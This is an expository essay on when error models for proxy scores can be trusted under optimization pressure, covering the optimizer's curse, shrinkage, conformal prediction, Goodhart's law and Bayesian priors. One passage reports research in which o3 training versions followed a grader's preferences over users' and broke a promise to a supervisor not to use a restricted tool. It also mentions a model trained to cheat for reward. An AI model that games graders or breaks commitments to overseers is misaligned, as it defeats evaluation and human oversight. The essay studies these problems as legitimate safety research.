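# When an Error Model for a Proxy Can Be Trusted Outside the Data

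## What an error model is and what it is asked to do

A proxy is a quantity people use to choose between options when they can't measure the quantity they care about. An employer ranks applicants by interview score because it can't observe their next ten years of work. A web company keeps the page design that did best in a two-week trial. Developers of language models train a reward model, a program that scores answers, on a limited set of human judgments, then adjust the language model until its answers score well. A proxy's error varies between options, so whoever picks the highest score is selecting partly for options whose scores are too high. Someone who knows something about how the proxy errs can correct for this. Anyone who builds a system that optimizes a score needs to know how far to trust that correction when the options chosen are unlike those on which the proxy was checked.

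The designer cares about an action's true value, V, but measuring it for every action is usually impractical or impossible. The proxy, U, is the score used in its place. The error is the proxy minus the true value, E = U − V, so a positive error means that the proxy score is too high. An error model is a probability distribution for an action's error, given its proxy score and any other features that the agent (the person, committee or program choosing the action) can observe. Because V = U − E, the error model also gives a distribution for the true value, so the agent can choose by expected true value instead of by raw score.

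Error models usually come from cases in which someone measured both U and V. Those cases are drawn from the base distribution, a supply of actions with a known record, such as the past decisions of human staff. An action is off-distribution if the base distribution never produces it, or produces it too rarely for anyone to have measured it. Whether an agent chooses such actions depends on the selection pressure, which is how strongly the choice favours high proxy scores. A convenient measure of this pressure is the n in "best of n", where the agent draws n candidates from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest proxy score.

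### Why the highest score disappoints

Selection causes trouble even when a proxy is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero for any action, whatever the action's true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent who always takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect that option to be worth less than its estimate. In the paper's simplest illustration, three options each have a true value of zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the agent should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten options, the expected disappointment grows to 1.54.

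*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof in two steps. It compares the option with the highest score (the winner) with the option that is truly best. The winner's true value is at most the best option's true value, so the winner's error (its score minus its true value) is at least the winner's score minus the best option's true value. The winner's score is also at least the best option's score, so the winner's error is at least as large as the best option's error. The best option is fixed before anyone computes a score, so its error averages zero, and the winner's error therefore averages zero or more. The proof does not require normal distributions or independent errors.

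The effect is largest when the options' true values are equal, because then the errors alone decide which option wins. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54, and with a gap of 3 between neighbouring values it falls to 0.07. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper, which replaced the results of a faulty simulation that had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.) The effect is also weaker when the options share errors, since an error that raises every score equally does not change which option wins.

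The curse is primarily a forecasting error. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the optimizer need not be making bad decisions, but the naive estimate of their results is too high. In the example with three worthless options, choosing any of them loses no value. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the distinction between forecast and decision exact for experiments that compare several treatments. They define regret as the true value of the best treatment minus the true value of the one selected. Regret depends only on which treatment is selected, so a correction can fix the forecast without changing the regret. In their simulations, the uncorrected averages were the best guide to which treatment to pick, though often a poor guide to how well it would do.

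An error model should estimate what the agent's chosen action is worth and change the choice where the proxy ranks the actions wrongly.

### Shrinkage, worked through

If the true values V and errors E of 100 candidates are independent standard normal variables, the proxy score U = V + E has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average gap between the largest and smallest of 100 standard normal draws as 5.015. By symmetry, the largest draw averages half of that, about 2.51. Multiplying by √2 gives the average proxy score of the highest-scoring candidate, about 3.55.

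V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so each accounts for half of any given score on average. The winner's 3.55 therefore consists, on average, of about 1.77 of true value and 1.77 of error. An agent that halves every score removes this bias from its estimate of the winner's value.

Halving is a case of shrinkage: pulling a proxy score toward a prior mean (the average true value that the agent expects before seeing any score) in proportion to how noisy the proxy is believed to be. With normal distributions and independent errors, the corrected score is the prior mean plus a fraction k of the distance from the prior mean to the raw score, where

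k = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of E / standard deviation of V)²).

If the errors are as spread out as the true values, k = ½, and the estimate keeps half of the proxy's distance from the mean. It keeps four fifths if the errors are half as spread out as the true values, and a fifth if they are twice as spread out.

Shrinkage can change which candidate the agent picks only if the error model gives candidates different values of k, because a single k leaves their order unchanged. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous writer titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 interventions. Half had well-grounded estimates (k = 0.8) and half had speculative ones (k = 0.2). All the true effects came from one distribution, so the two groups differed only in how noisy their estimates were. Ranking by raw estimates, the evaluator chose a speculative intervention 93% of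 the time, and was usually wrong to. After shrinking each estimate according to its noise, it chose a grounded one 90% of the time, and was right to in about three quarters of the runs.

### What the correction guarantees

The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose the true values come from the assumed prior and the errors from the assumed error distribution, and each candidate's corrected score is its expected true value given everything observed. Then whichever candidate the agent picks based on those observations, its true value will on average equal its corrected score.

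"On average" means over repeated draws of both the true values and the errors. In the case above, a single winner's true value still scatters around its halved score with a standard deviation of 0.71. The guarantee also does not hold for a candidate of some fixed true value. A candidate with V = 3 receives a halved score of 1.5 on average, which is far too low. Smith and Winkler treat this as a matter of what the agent conditions on. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, while the corrected ones are unbiased given the raw estimates. The agent knows the raw estimates but not the true values when it chooses, so it can use only the second property.

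Selection does no harm here because it adds no information. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for online experiments at Meta, which launches only product changes whose estimated effect clears a threshold. The estimate already determines whether a change cleared the threshold, so the probability of selection cancels out of Bayes' rule. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 experiments, the raw estimates for the selected experiments were too high on average, while the errors in the shrunken estimates were centred on zero. The result holds only if each estimate comes with its own fresh draw of the true value. If a team tests a single change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests, the correction no longer suffices and the team has to model the selection itself.

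All of this depends on the agent having the two distributions right. Suppose the errors of the 100 candidates have a standard deviation of 2, but the agent believes it is 1. The winner's score now averages 5.61, which the agent halves to get an expected true value of 2.80. The right fraction was a fifth, which gives the actual average of 1.12. The agent corrected for the curse with the right formula, but because it had the wrong standard deviation, it still expects two and a half times what it gets.

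Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution of true effects can do more damage than assuming the wrong spread. When Mudd and colleagues drew true effects from a distribution with much heavier tails than their normal prior, uniform shrinkage did worse than no correction because it shrank large effects that were real. Their method therefore shrinks extreme estimates less. In 167 experiments that Meta later repeated on new samples, the average absolute gap between the estimate and the repeated result was 1.280 thousandths for raw estimates, 1.121 for uniform shrinkage and 1.012 for their method. This is a respectable gain for a correction whose prior was surely not exactly right.

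### When an error model is credible

The Meta result also illustrates what justifies relying on an error model. The experiments were of a familiar kind and the company had repeated them, so the model's predicted error could be compared with an observed error.

An error model is credible if there is a stated reason to expect it to hold where it is used. The reason may be data that include actions like the ones the agent will choose. It may also be a known mechanism. In a randomized trial, for example, random assignment and the sample size determine how far an average is likely to stray by chance, even for treatments nobody has tried before. Or the reason may be a proven bound on how far the score can be from the true value. Credibility depends on where the model is used, so the same model can be credible for actions chosen by human staff but not for actions found by a powerful search.

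An agent can fit k on measured cases and then multiply every score by it, including scores higher than any in the data, and nothing in the formula shows where the data end. Ben-Haim asks of the Bayesian solution, "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability densities for the true values and for the estimates. People disagree about whether a carefully chosen prior can answer that question. titotal observes that charities with good data on actual outcomes tend to be the ones where the uncertainty was small to begin with, and the point applies widely.

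Optimization makes the mismatch worse. Most of the data come from actions that are common under the base distribution, while optimization favors the highest-scoring actions, which are rare under it. An action can score high because it is very good or because the proxy is very wrong about it, and the harder the search, the more it matters which is more common among high-scoring actions. So the agent may lack a credible error model for the actions where it needs one. A designer can assume larger errors where data are lacking, gather new data from the actions that the search selects, or keep the search close to the base distribution, as an agent called a quantilizer does.

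### An example with a rare exploit

A small numerical example shows the problem. Nearly all actions in the base distribution are ordinary, and the proxy is good for these. One in 10,000 is an exploit, which is an action with a high proxy score and a very low true value.

| | Ordinary action | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the base distribution | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Proxy score U | normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 6 |
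| True value V | normal, mean 0.8U, standard deviation 0.6 | −100 |
| Error E = U − V | normal, mean 0.2U, standard deviation 0.6 | 106 |
| Corrected score, 0.8U | right on average | 4.8 |

A designer who fits an error model to measurements of ordinary actions will correctly find that the expected true value is 0.8 times the score, with a standard deviation of 0.6. For ordinary actions, the model is fully credible, and every prediction is right on average. For an exploit that scores 6, it predicts a true value of 4.8, with a 95% range from about 3.6 to 6.0. The actual value is −100, so the prediction is too high by 104.8, or about 175 of the model's standard deviations.

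Exploits lower the average true value of actions picked at random from the base distribution by only 0.01. But an ordinary action scores above 6 only about once in a billion draws, so an exploit is chosen practically every time one is among the candidates. With 100 candidates, this happens in 1% of choices and cuts the average true value of the chosen action from 2.0 to about 1.0. With 10,000 candidates, it happens in 63% of choices, and the average true value falls to about −62, while the corrected score of the chosen action averages about 4.2.

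Shrinkage does not help the agent avoid any of this, because multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the exploit on top. Mudd and colleagues shrink extreme scores less, with good reason for product experiments, but doing that here would raise the exploit's corrected score back toward 6.

The error comes from the prior, not from Bayes' rule. If the prior included the exploits at their actual frequency and score, the agent would assign an expected value of −100 to any action scoring exactly 6 and would choose the next-highest-scoring candidate. But the designer has no reason to include the exploits. Measuring more ordinary actions only estimates the 0.8 and the 0.6 more precisely, which makes the prediction of 4.8 look more certain.

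## Checking whether the data cover what the optimizer will choose

A designer fits an error model by drawing a curve of true value against proxy score through the measured cases. The curve gives the corrected score, and the scatter around it gives the uncertainty. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this for language models that grade other models' answers. The proxy is the score from a cheap "judge" model, and a stronger model that costs 16 times as much supplies the "oracle" labels that stand in for the true value. They took answers to 4,961 prompts from five systems, used oracle labels for as few as 5% of them, and fitted a rising curve from judge score to label. Without this correction, the 95% confidence intervals computed from judge scores missed the true average in all 50 repetitions. With it, the intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time.

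Reward models are trained on less direct evidence. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns scores that predict which one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A designer therefore cannot learn from comparisons alone whether the best available answer is any good, and needs further measurements to build an error model for V on an absolute scale.

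### What held-out data can show

A fitted model is usually tested by holding back some of the measured cases and checking how well it predicts them. Conformal prediction, a method from the 1990s, uses the errors on those cases to build an interval that contains a new true value with a guaranteed probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version. The designer fixes a prediction rule, such as 0.8U, and computes how far it misses on each held-out case. For a 95% interval, the designer sorts the misses by size and uses the one about 95% of the way up as the half-width. If a new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its miss is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the interval contains the new true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

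In the running example, the half-width is about 1.18. The resulting intervals contain the true value for 95% of ordinary actions and for no exploits. Because only one action in 10,000 is an exploit, the overall coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) is still 94.99%.

The guarantee is about an average over the distribution the data came from, so it can hold even when the model is wrong about every action that a strong optimizer picks.

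### Two models that agree on every measurement

Suppose the designer has measured 1,000 ordinary actions, and the highest score was 3.2. One error model puts the expected true value at 0.8U for every score U. A second model is identical up to a score of 4 but subtracts a penalty c above that. Both models assign the same probability to every measurement, whatever the size of c, so the data can't be used to choose between them or to estimate c.

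The support of the data is the set of actions that the source can produce. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, point out that the data do not determine an expected value or a quantile outside the support unless the analyst adds an assumption. *Engression* (2023) measures this uncertainty as the largest disagreement outside the support between two functions that agree perfectly on it. The disagreement has no limit if the designer allows any function, but it is zero if the designer allows only straight lines, because two points fix a line.

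The exploits in the running example are technically inside the support, since a large enough sample from the base distribution would contain them. But a designer with 1,000 measurements is in much the same position as one whose data could never contain an exploit.

Pfister and Bühlmann suggest a fairly weak extra assumption: outside the data, the function's slope stays between the shallowest and steepest slopes found inside the data. This gives an upper and a lower bound that usually spread apart with distance from the data. It does not help in the running example, because the measured relationship has a slope of 0.8 everywhere. The two bounds are therefore the same line, and the prediction for a score of 6 is again exactly 4.8. The assumption is reasonable for many smooth physical relationships, but an exploit is a break in the relationship. A Bayesian prior can allow for such a break only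 if it gives some weight to a model that has it (a condition called realizability).

### Reweighting old data to resemble new choices

Even if the optimizer favours unusual actions, the old data may include similar ones, and the designer can give those more weight. Each measured action's weight is its probability under the new procedure divided by its probability under the base distribution. In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) derive their method from the fact that the average of any quantity over the new choices equals its weighted average over the old ones.

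The identity depends on two conditions. First, an action with given observed features must have the same distribution of true values as before. Best of n meets this condition when the score is the only feature, because the choice depends on nothing else. Training may not, because a model that has learned to produce flattering answers changes the distribution of true values at a given score. Second, the base distribution must give some probability to everything the new procedure might choose, since otherwise the weight would require dividing by zero. Joshi and colleagues' method avoids estimating every weight, which is hard for images and other complex inputs, but it still relies on the first condition and needs unlabelled examples of the new cases.

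Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of test cases from the same source, but only 82.2% when the researchers sampled test cases so that two of the five features shifted. Weighting the prediction errors on held-out cases raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because the intervals depended mostly on a few heavily weighted cases.

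The weighted method also shows when the data cover a new case too poorly. It includes the new case's error as a value of unknown size, with that case's own weight. If this weight is more than 5% of the total, a 95% interval becomes infinitely wide.

A designer can work out when this happens for best of n without measuring any true values, because the weights depend only on scores. If an action outscores a share F of the base distribution, best of n is nF^(n−1) times as likely to return it as a single random draw is. This ratio is the action's weight, and it is close to n for the very highest scores. The weights of 1,000 measured actions average one, so they add up to about 1,000, and an action with a weight above roughly 50 gets an infinite 95% interval. With 1,000 measurements, every possible winner therefore gets a finite interval only up to about best of 50. At best of 100, nearly half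 of the winners get an infinite interval, and at best of 10,000 almost all do.

Even a finite interval does not rule out large losses, because coverage depends only on how often the true value falls outside the interval, regardless of how far. With best-of-50 selection, the optimizer chooses an exploit about 0.5% of the time. This is well within the 5% miss rate that the guarantee allows, but it lowers the average true value of the chosen action from 1.8 to 1.3.

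Many analysts judge reweighted data by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative. For 1,000 measurements reweighted to represent best-of-100 selection, it is about 20. A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one can mislead. Landesberg and Narayan reweighted one system's logged answers to estimate how good other systems were. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, yet the estimates ranked only 47% of the pairs of systems correctly, which is about what chance would give.

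Smoothing had evened out the weights, but the log still contained few answers like those the other systems give. For systems that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell in the region typical of the new system. The smallest standard error that any such reweighting can reach is proportional to α/√β, where α is the share of new choices in a region and β is the share of old data there. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged data when less than 70% of it falls in the typical region, and only near-copies of the original system met that threshold.

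### When the choice depends on the data

So far the new procedure has not depended on the measurements, but an optimizer's choices usually do. A protein designer, for example, measures some proteins, trains a model on them, and uses the model to choose which proteins to make next, so different measurements would have led to different proteins. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this feedback covariate shift and adapts the weighted method to it. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the treatment to agents that choose repeatedly. Both still require the relationship between features and true values to stay the same. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) adds that more optimization should make the shift more severe.

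Those results hold for any one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the designer has already chosen, but not necessarily when the designer uses them to choose which policy to deploy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a designer who estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the boldest one that still looks safe. This favours policies whose risk the designer has underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse applied to the safety check, and it invalidates the guarantee. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) likewise finds that several standard risk guarantees do not directly apply when a policy keeps learning from its own results.

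Prinster and colleagues fix this problem by starting from a policy with a known safe record. They cap how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old one does. They then raise the cap step by step, only as far as the old data can support, and stop before the estimated risk plus a margin exceeds what the user will tolerate. This gives a finite-sample guarantee if the harm from a single action has a known limit.

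### What selection does to a rare exploit

In the running example, the designer can run audits, each of which measures the true value of an action drawn at random from the base distribution. Each audit has a 0.9999 probability of missing the exploits, so the probability that 1,000 audits find none is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. Finding none in 1,000 audits rules out, at 95% confidence, only exploit rates above about 0.3%, which is 30 times the actual rate. The designer would need about 30,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit.

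The optimizer looks at a very different mix of actions.

| Actions considered | Ordinary actions, as a share of the base distribution | Exploits among the actions considered |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Score above 3 | 0.135% | 6.9% |
| Score above 4 | 0.0032% | 76% |
| Score above 5 | 0.00003% | 99.7% |

Every row has the same number of exploits, but the number of ordinary actions falls so quickly that the exploits soon outnumber them. Best of 6,900 picks an exploit about half the time.

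If a share p of the base distribution consists of exploits, the probability that m audits miss them all and that best of n then picks one is

(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^n].

With 1,000 audits and 10,000 candidates, this probability is 57% in the running example. The designer does not know p, but can calculate the highest probability for any p, which is 72%. Random audits are a weak defence when the optimizer examines more actions than the auditor does. If the designer had instead measured actions scoring above 4, the first few would almost certainly have included an exploit.

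### Three links between selection and error

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways a proxy can fail under optimization. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) To judge an error model, it helps to separate chance error, error that is larger in some regions, and error caused by the chooser responding to the scoring.

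Chance error is the mildest case. It produces the optimizer's curse, which shrinkage corrects. Measurements from the base distribution are enough to fit that correction, and more measurements improve it.

Some errors are larger in particular regions, and selection moves the choice into those regions. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can withstand. No number of readings from calm days would reveal this. The exploits in the running example are also errors of this kind. To detect them, the designer needs measurements from the regions where the errors are large, or some knowledge of how the instrument works.

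The hardest case is when the chooser responds to the scoring. A teacher who knows which test the school will use can train pupils for that test. This changes the relationship the designer measured between scores and ability, and reweighting the old measurements cannot recover the new relationship.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this kind of response in language models. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards, and the two look the same while the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented documents such as news articles and textbook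 passages. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The difference in how often the copies used a given style shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

They applied this to several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between other authorities, the differences were smaller and changed less across versions. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing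 the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The researchers tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. The model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The evidence is limited because the versions came from a run without safety training, the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the beliefs were artificial. The result is still directly relevant to error models, because every paired measurement comes from a case that someone graded. If a model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader wants, the measured errors describe its behaviour under that belief. Collecting more graded cases may not help, since a model that seeks the grader's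 approval can behave perfectly in all of them.

### The tail of the error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when increasingly extreme selection for high scores finds good actions and when it finds large errors, assuming the error is independent of the true value. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a power law, they become rare slowly, so a single enormous error is a real possibility.

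| True value | Error | What El-Mhamdi and Hoang find among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation between proxy and true value fades very slowly, and the expected true value keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The correlation reaches zero and the expected true value levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The correlation turns negative, and the expected true value rises and then falls back to the average without selection |
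| Power law | Power law | The proxy becomes excellent if the error has the thinner tail, and the correlation turns negative if the error has the thicker one |

A high overall correlation between the proxy and the true value gives little protection. In the example they plot for the third row, the correlation is above 0.9999 across all options, yet extreme selection still loses everything that milder selection had gained. For power-law errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive, and with 0.99 the limit is the top 14%.

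They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, using a proxy that understated how far past recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. The version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539.

Independence between the error and the true value is a strong assumption, and dropping it can change the result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that for normal distributions, dependence changes only the rate at which the expected true value grows with the threshold. If the true value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected true value among actions scoring above a high threshold grows like (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the threshold. Ordinary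 actions in the running example have a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = −0.2, which gives 0.8, as before. With a power-law error that tends to be larger for worse options, the expected true value sinks to its minimum as the threshold rises, and in the paper's example it sinks faster when the tail is thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but the expected true value falls without limit because the error's tail is thickest for the worst options.

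All of these results concern very rare events, about which a sample provides the least information. Two error distributions could be identical up to the 99.9th percentile, after which one continues as a normal distribution and the other as a power law. A sample of 1,000 errors would contain one from above that percentile on average, and often none. We couldn't tell which distribution the sample came from using the mean and variance of the remaining errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how best to infer the tail from a sample, and note that the available sample is often biased as well.

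To examine the tail of real reward models' scores, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, scored 16,000 responses from a language model. The scores looked roughly normal. Because random sampling explores the extreme tail poorly, they also searched directly for text with very high scores, but this raised the scores only slightly. They concluded that the scores were consistent with a thin tail. However, they could observe only the scores, and a thin tail in the scores suggests a thin tail in the errors but doesn't prove it. Sampling alone can also easily miss the problem, since in the running example 16,000 draws from the base distribution contain no exploit about 20% of the time.

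### A calculation with five outputs

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) works through a case small enough to compute exactly. A system can produce five outputs, and there are two alternative proxies for their true value.

| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True value | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
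| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A random output has an average true value of 0.3085. Proxy A is nearly right about the common outputs but badly overrates the rare ones, d and e. Under best of n, the average true value first rises, reaching about 0.680 at n = 8. By n = 100 it has dropped to 0.290, which is worse than choosing at random, and it approaches 0.100 as e is selected nearly every time. A smoother method, which stands in for training, gradually shifts probability toward high scores. Its average true value peaks at about 0.666 and ends at 0.398. A third method, which stands in for editing a prompt, can shift probability only along one dimension and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.603 because it cannot put all the probability on e.

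Proxy B overrates the most common output, and selection lowers the average true value from the start, to 0.179 at best of 2. The restricted method does no better than the others here, ending with an average true value of about 0.042 and an average proxy score of 0.870.

Measuring outputs from the base distribution would expose proxy B's error more easily than proxy A's. Proxy B has an average error of 0.44, which a handful of measurements would reveal. Proxy A has an average error of −0.008, because it slightly underrates b and c, and this cancels its overrating of d and e. A designer who checked only the average would therefore find proxy A almost perfectly calibrated. Measuring 100 random outputs would very probably reveal the error in d, but there is a 61% chance that none of them would be e, where the error is largest.

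Distance from the base distribution is not a reliable guide to this danger either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1. A tiny change that raises that output's probability from a third to 0.4 also raises the average error from a third to 0.4. Moving most of the probability to one of the other outputs is a change about 20 times as large, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but it lowers the average error to 0.15.

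### When the measured data are enough

An optimizer that selects only mildly may never leave the region that the data cover. By the formula for missed exploits, if the designer runs 100 random audits for every candidate the optimizer will examine, there is at most a 0.37% chance that the audits find no exploit and the optimizer then picks one. This bound holds whatever share of the base distribution consists of exploits. A single best-of-100 choice therefore requires 10,000 audits. The count must include every candidate the agent will ever examine, so an agent that makes 1,000 such choices examines 100,000 candidates and needs 10 million audits for the same assurance. The bound also assumes that the candidates keep coming from the base distribution.

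Strong selection can also be safe if the old data overlap the new choices well or the relationship between proxy and true value stays the same. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their correction on one system and checked it against a few oracle labels for each of the other systems. The average error after correction was close to zero for a copy of the system, a more expensive model and a version with an improved prompt. For a system instructed to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average. This check compares averages, so it could still miss a rare exploit.

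A known mechanism can justify using an error model outside the range of the data. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of an engineer who measures gravity in a laboratory and uses the result to compute the energy needed to launch a rocket, which works because the same law holds in both places. They contrast this with a doctor who knows how a drug affects adults but has no such law for infants. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that predictions can remain valid arbitrarily far from the data if the relationship belongs to a suitably restricted class, such as functions that continue in a straight line beyond the data. The restriction has to be justified by something other than the data.

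The most useful mechanism limits the size of the error. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than b in either direction, for any action. The chosen action's true value is then at least its score minus b. Its score is at least as high as that of the truly best action, whose score is at least its true value minus b. So the chosen action is worth at most 2b less than the best one, however hard the agent searches. A timer accurate to a millisecond limits the error in this way when an agent searches for the fastest program, as long as no program can interfere with the timer.

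## Choosing a prior where the data run out

When neither measurements nor a known mechanism settle how a proxy errs, a designer can still write down a probability distribution for the error. Bayesians have a good argument for doing so. People have some opinion even about actions nobody has measured, and a prior can express a vague opinion by spreading its probability widely. Once the prior contains everything the agent believes, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected true value, because any other rule would sometimes pick an action that the agent itself expects to be worse. On this view, a designer always has an error model, even if it hasn't been written down.

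In the running example, even a small prior probability of exploits can keep the agent from choosing one. One action in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 6 and is worth −100. Suppose the designer has run 1,000 audits without finding an exploit, but still assigns a probability of one in a thousand to exploits existing at this rate. The agent then finds a candidate that scores 6. Ordinary actions score that high about once in a billion draws, whereas exploits, if they exist at this rate, turn up once in 10,000 draws. The odds that this candidate is an exploit are therefore about 100 to 1, and its expected true value is about −99, so the agent rejects it.

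A far smaller prior probability of an exploit would also have led the agent to avoid the high scorer. With 10,000 candidates, the best ordinary one is worth about 3.1 on average, so the agent avoids the high scorer once the posterior probability of an exploit exceeds 1.6%. A prior of about one in six million is enough to reach that threshold.

However, the designer must have imagined the right kind of exploit. If the prior allows only for exploits that score 8, the expected value at a score of 6 is still 4.8, and the agent picks the exploit. The prior must also be skewed in the right direction. In *All I know is Goodhart*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers a designer who knows only that the proxy and the true objective differ, and who gives every possible gap the same probability as its mirror image. The expected gap is then zero for every policy, so an agent that maximizes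 expected true value behaves exactly like one that maximizes the proxy.

### Demski's case against the mixture

Armstrong argued that designers can avoid Goodhart's law by giving an agent a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single best guess. Demski (2019) disagrees in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, and also withdraws an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning at least deals with chance error.

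The argument starts from the intuition that a probability-weighted sum of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect function for scoring actions. People who fear what hard optimization does to each proxy should therefore fear what it does to the average. The average may be closer to the truth and may hold up under more selection pressure, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree. The mixture gives the agent some reason to avoid actions that are terrible under one hypothesis, but this reason is weak because moderate gains under many hypotheses can outweigh a disaster under one.

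Demski then asks what would make the prior trustworthy. If the true value does come from the stated distribution, maximizing expected value is objectively best, since the distribution already accounts for extreme cases and adversaries. The Bayesian argument also works if the distribution exactly matches the designer's beliefs. Demski accepts both points but doubts that any prior in a working program meets either condition, because the world is far more complicated than any distribution a program can hold, and people may not have precise beliefs to record. A prior used in practice can at best be good enough, and the designer still has to explain in what sense it is good enough.

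### When no hypothesis is true

Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. Suppose instead that a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads two thirds of the time, or one third. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up. After 10,000 flips, one side typically leads by about 80. The agent then favours a false hypothesis by more than a trillion trillion to one. If the flips continue long enough, it will become equally sure of the other hypothesis, and it will keep switching between the two without end.

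Anyone keeping a record would also notice that the agent keeps predicting heads with a probability of about two thirds when heads comes up half the time. Demski calls an agent calibrated if nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. Bayesian updating does not ensure calibration, and the agent here can't correct itself because "one half" is not among its hypotheses. A simpler procedure that compared past predictions with outcomes would soon fix the problem, even with no theory of why the predictions were off.

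For this reason, Demski thinks calibrated learning handles chance error better than Bayesian learning does. In Demski's example, the options that a learner estimates at above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers its estimates for all such options, and the options it then ranks highest might have estimates of about 0.989. If those estimates are inflated too, the learner needs another round of outcomes to detect this.

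Calibration therefore needs feedback from the actions whose values are being predicted. A designer with no measured outcomes near a score of 6 has nothing to calibrate there, and Demski says that extreme, rarely encountered values remain a concern even with calibration. An agent could instead recognize when it has too little evidence and decline to make an estimate. Demski calls this "knows-what-it-knows" learning and distinguishes it from calibration. For an action that scores 6, a fitted line gives a value of 4.8, but such an agent would report that it has no basis for a prediction.

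Bayesian mixtures keep one guarantee without realizability. Under the standard log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, a mixture's total score over any sequence of observations falls short of each hypothesis's total by at most log(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's starting weight. But this only makes the mixture nearly as good as the best hypothesis in it, which may be poor. The guarantee also covers only observed outcomes, so it does not limit the loss from an action whose true value nobody measures.

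### How much weight the truth needs

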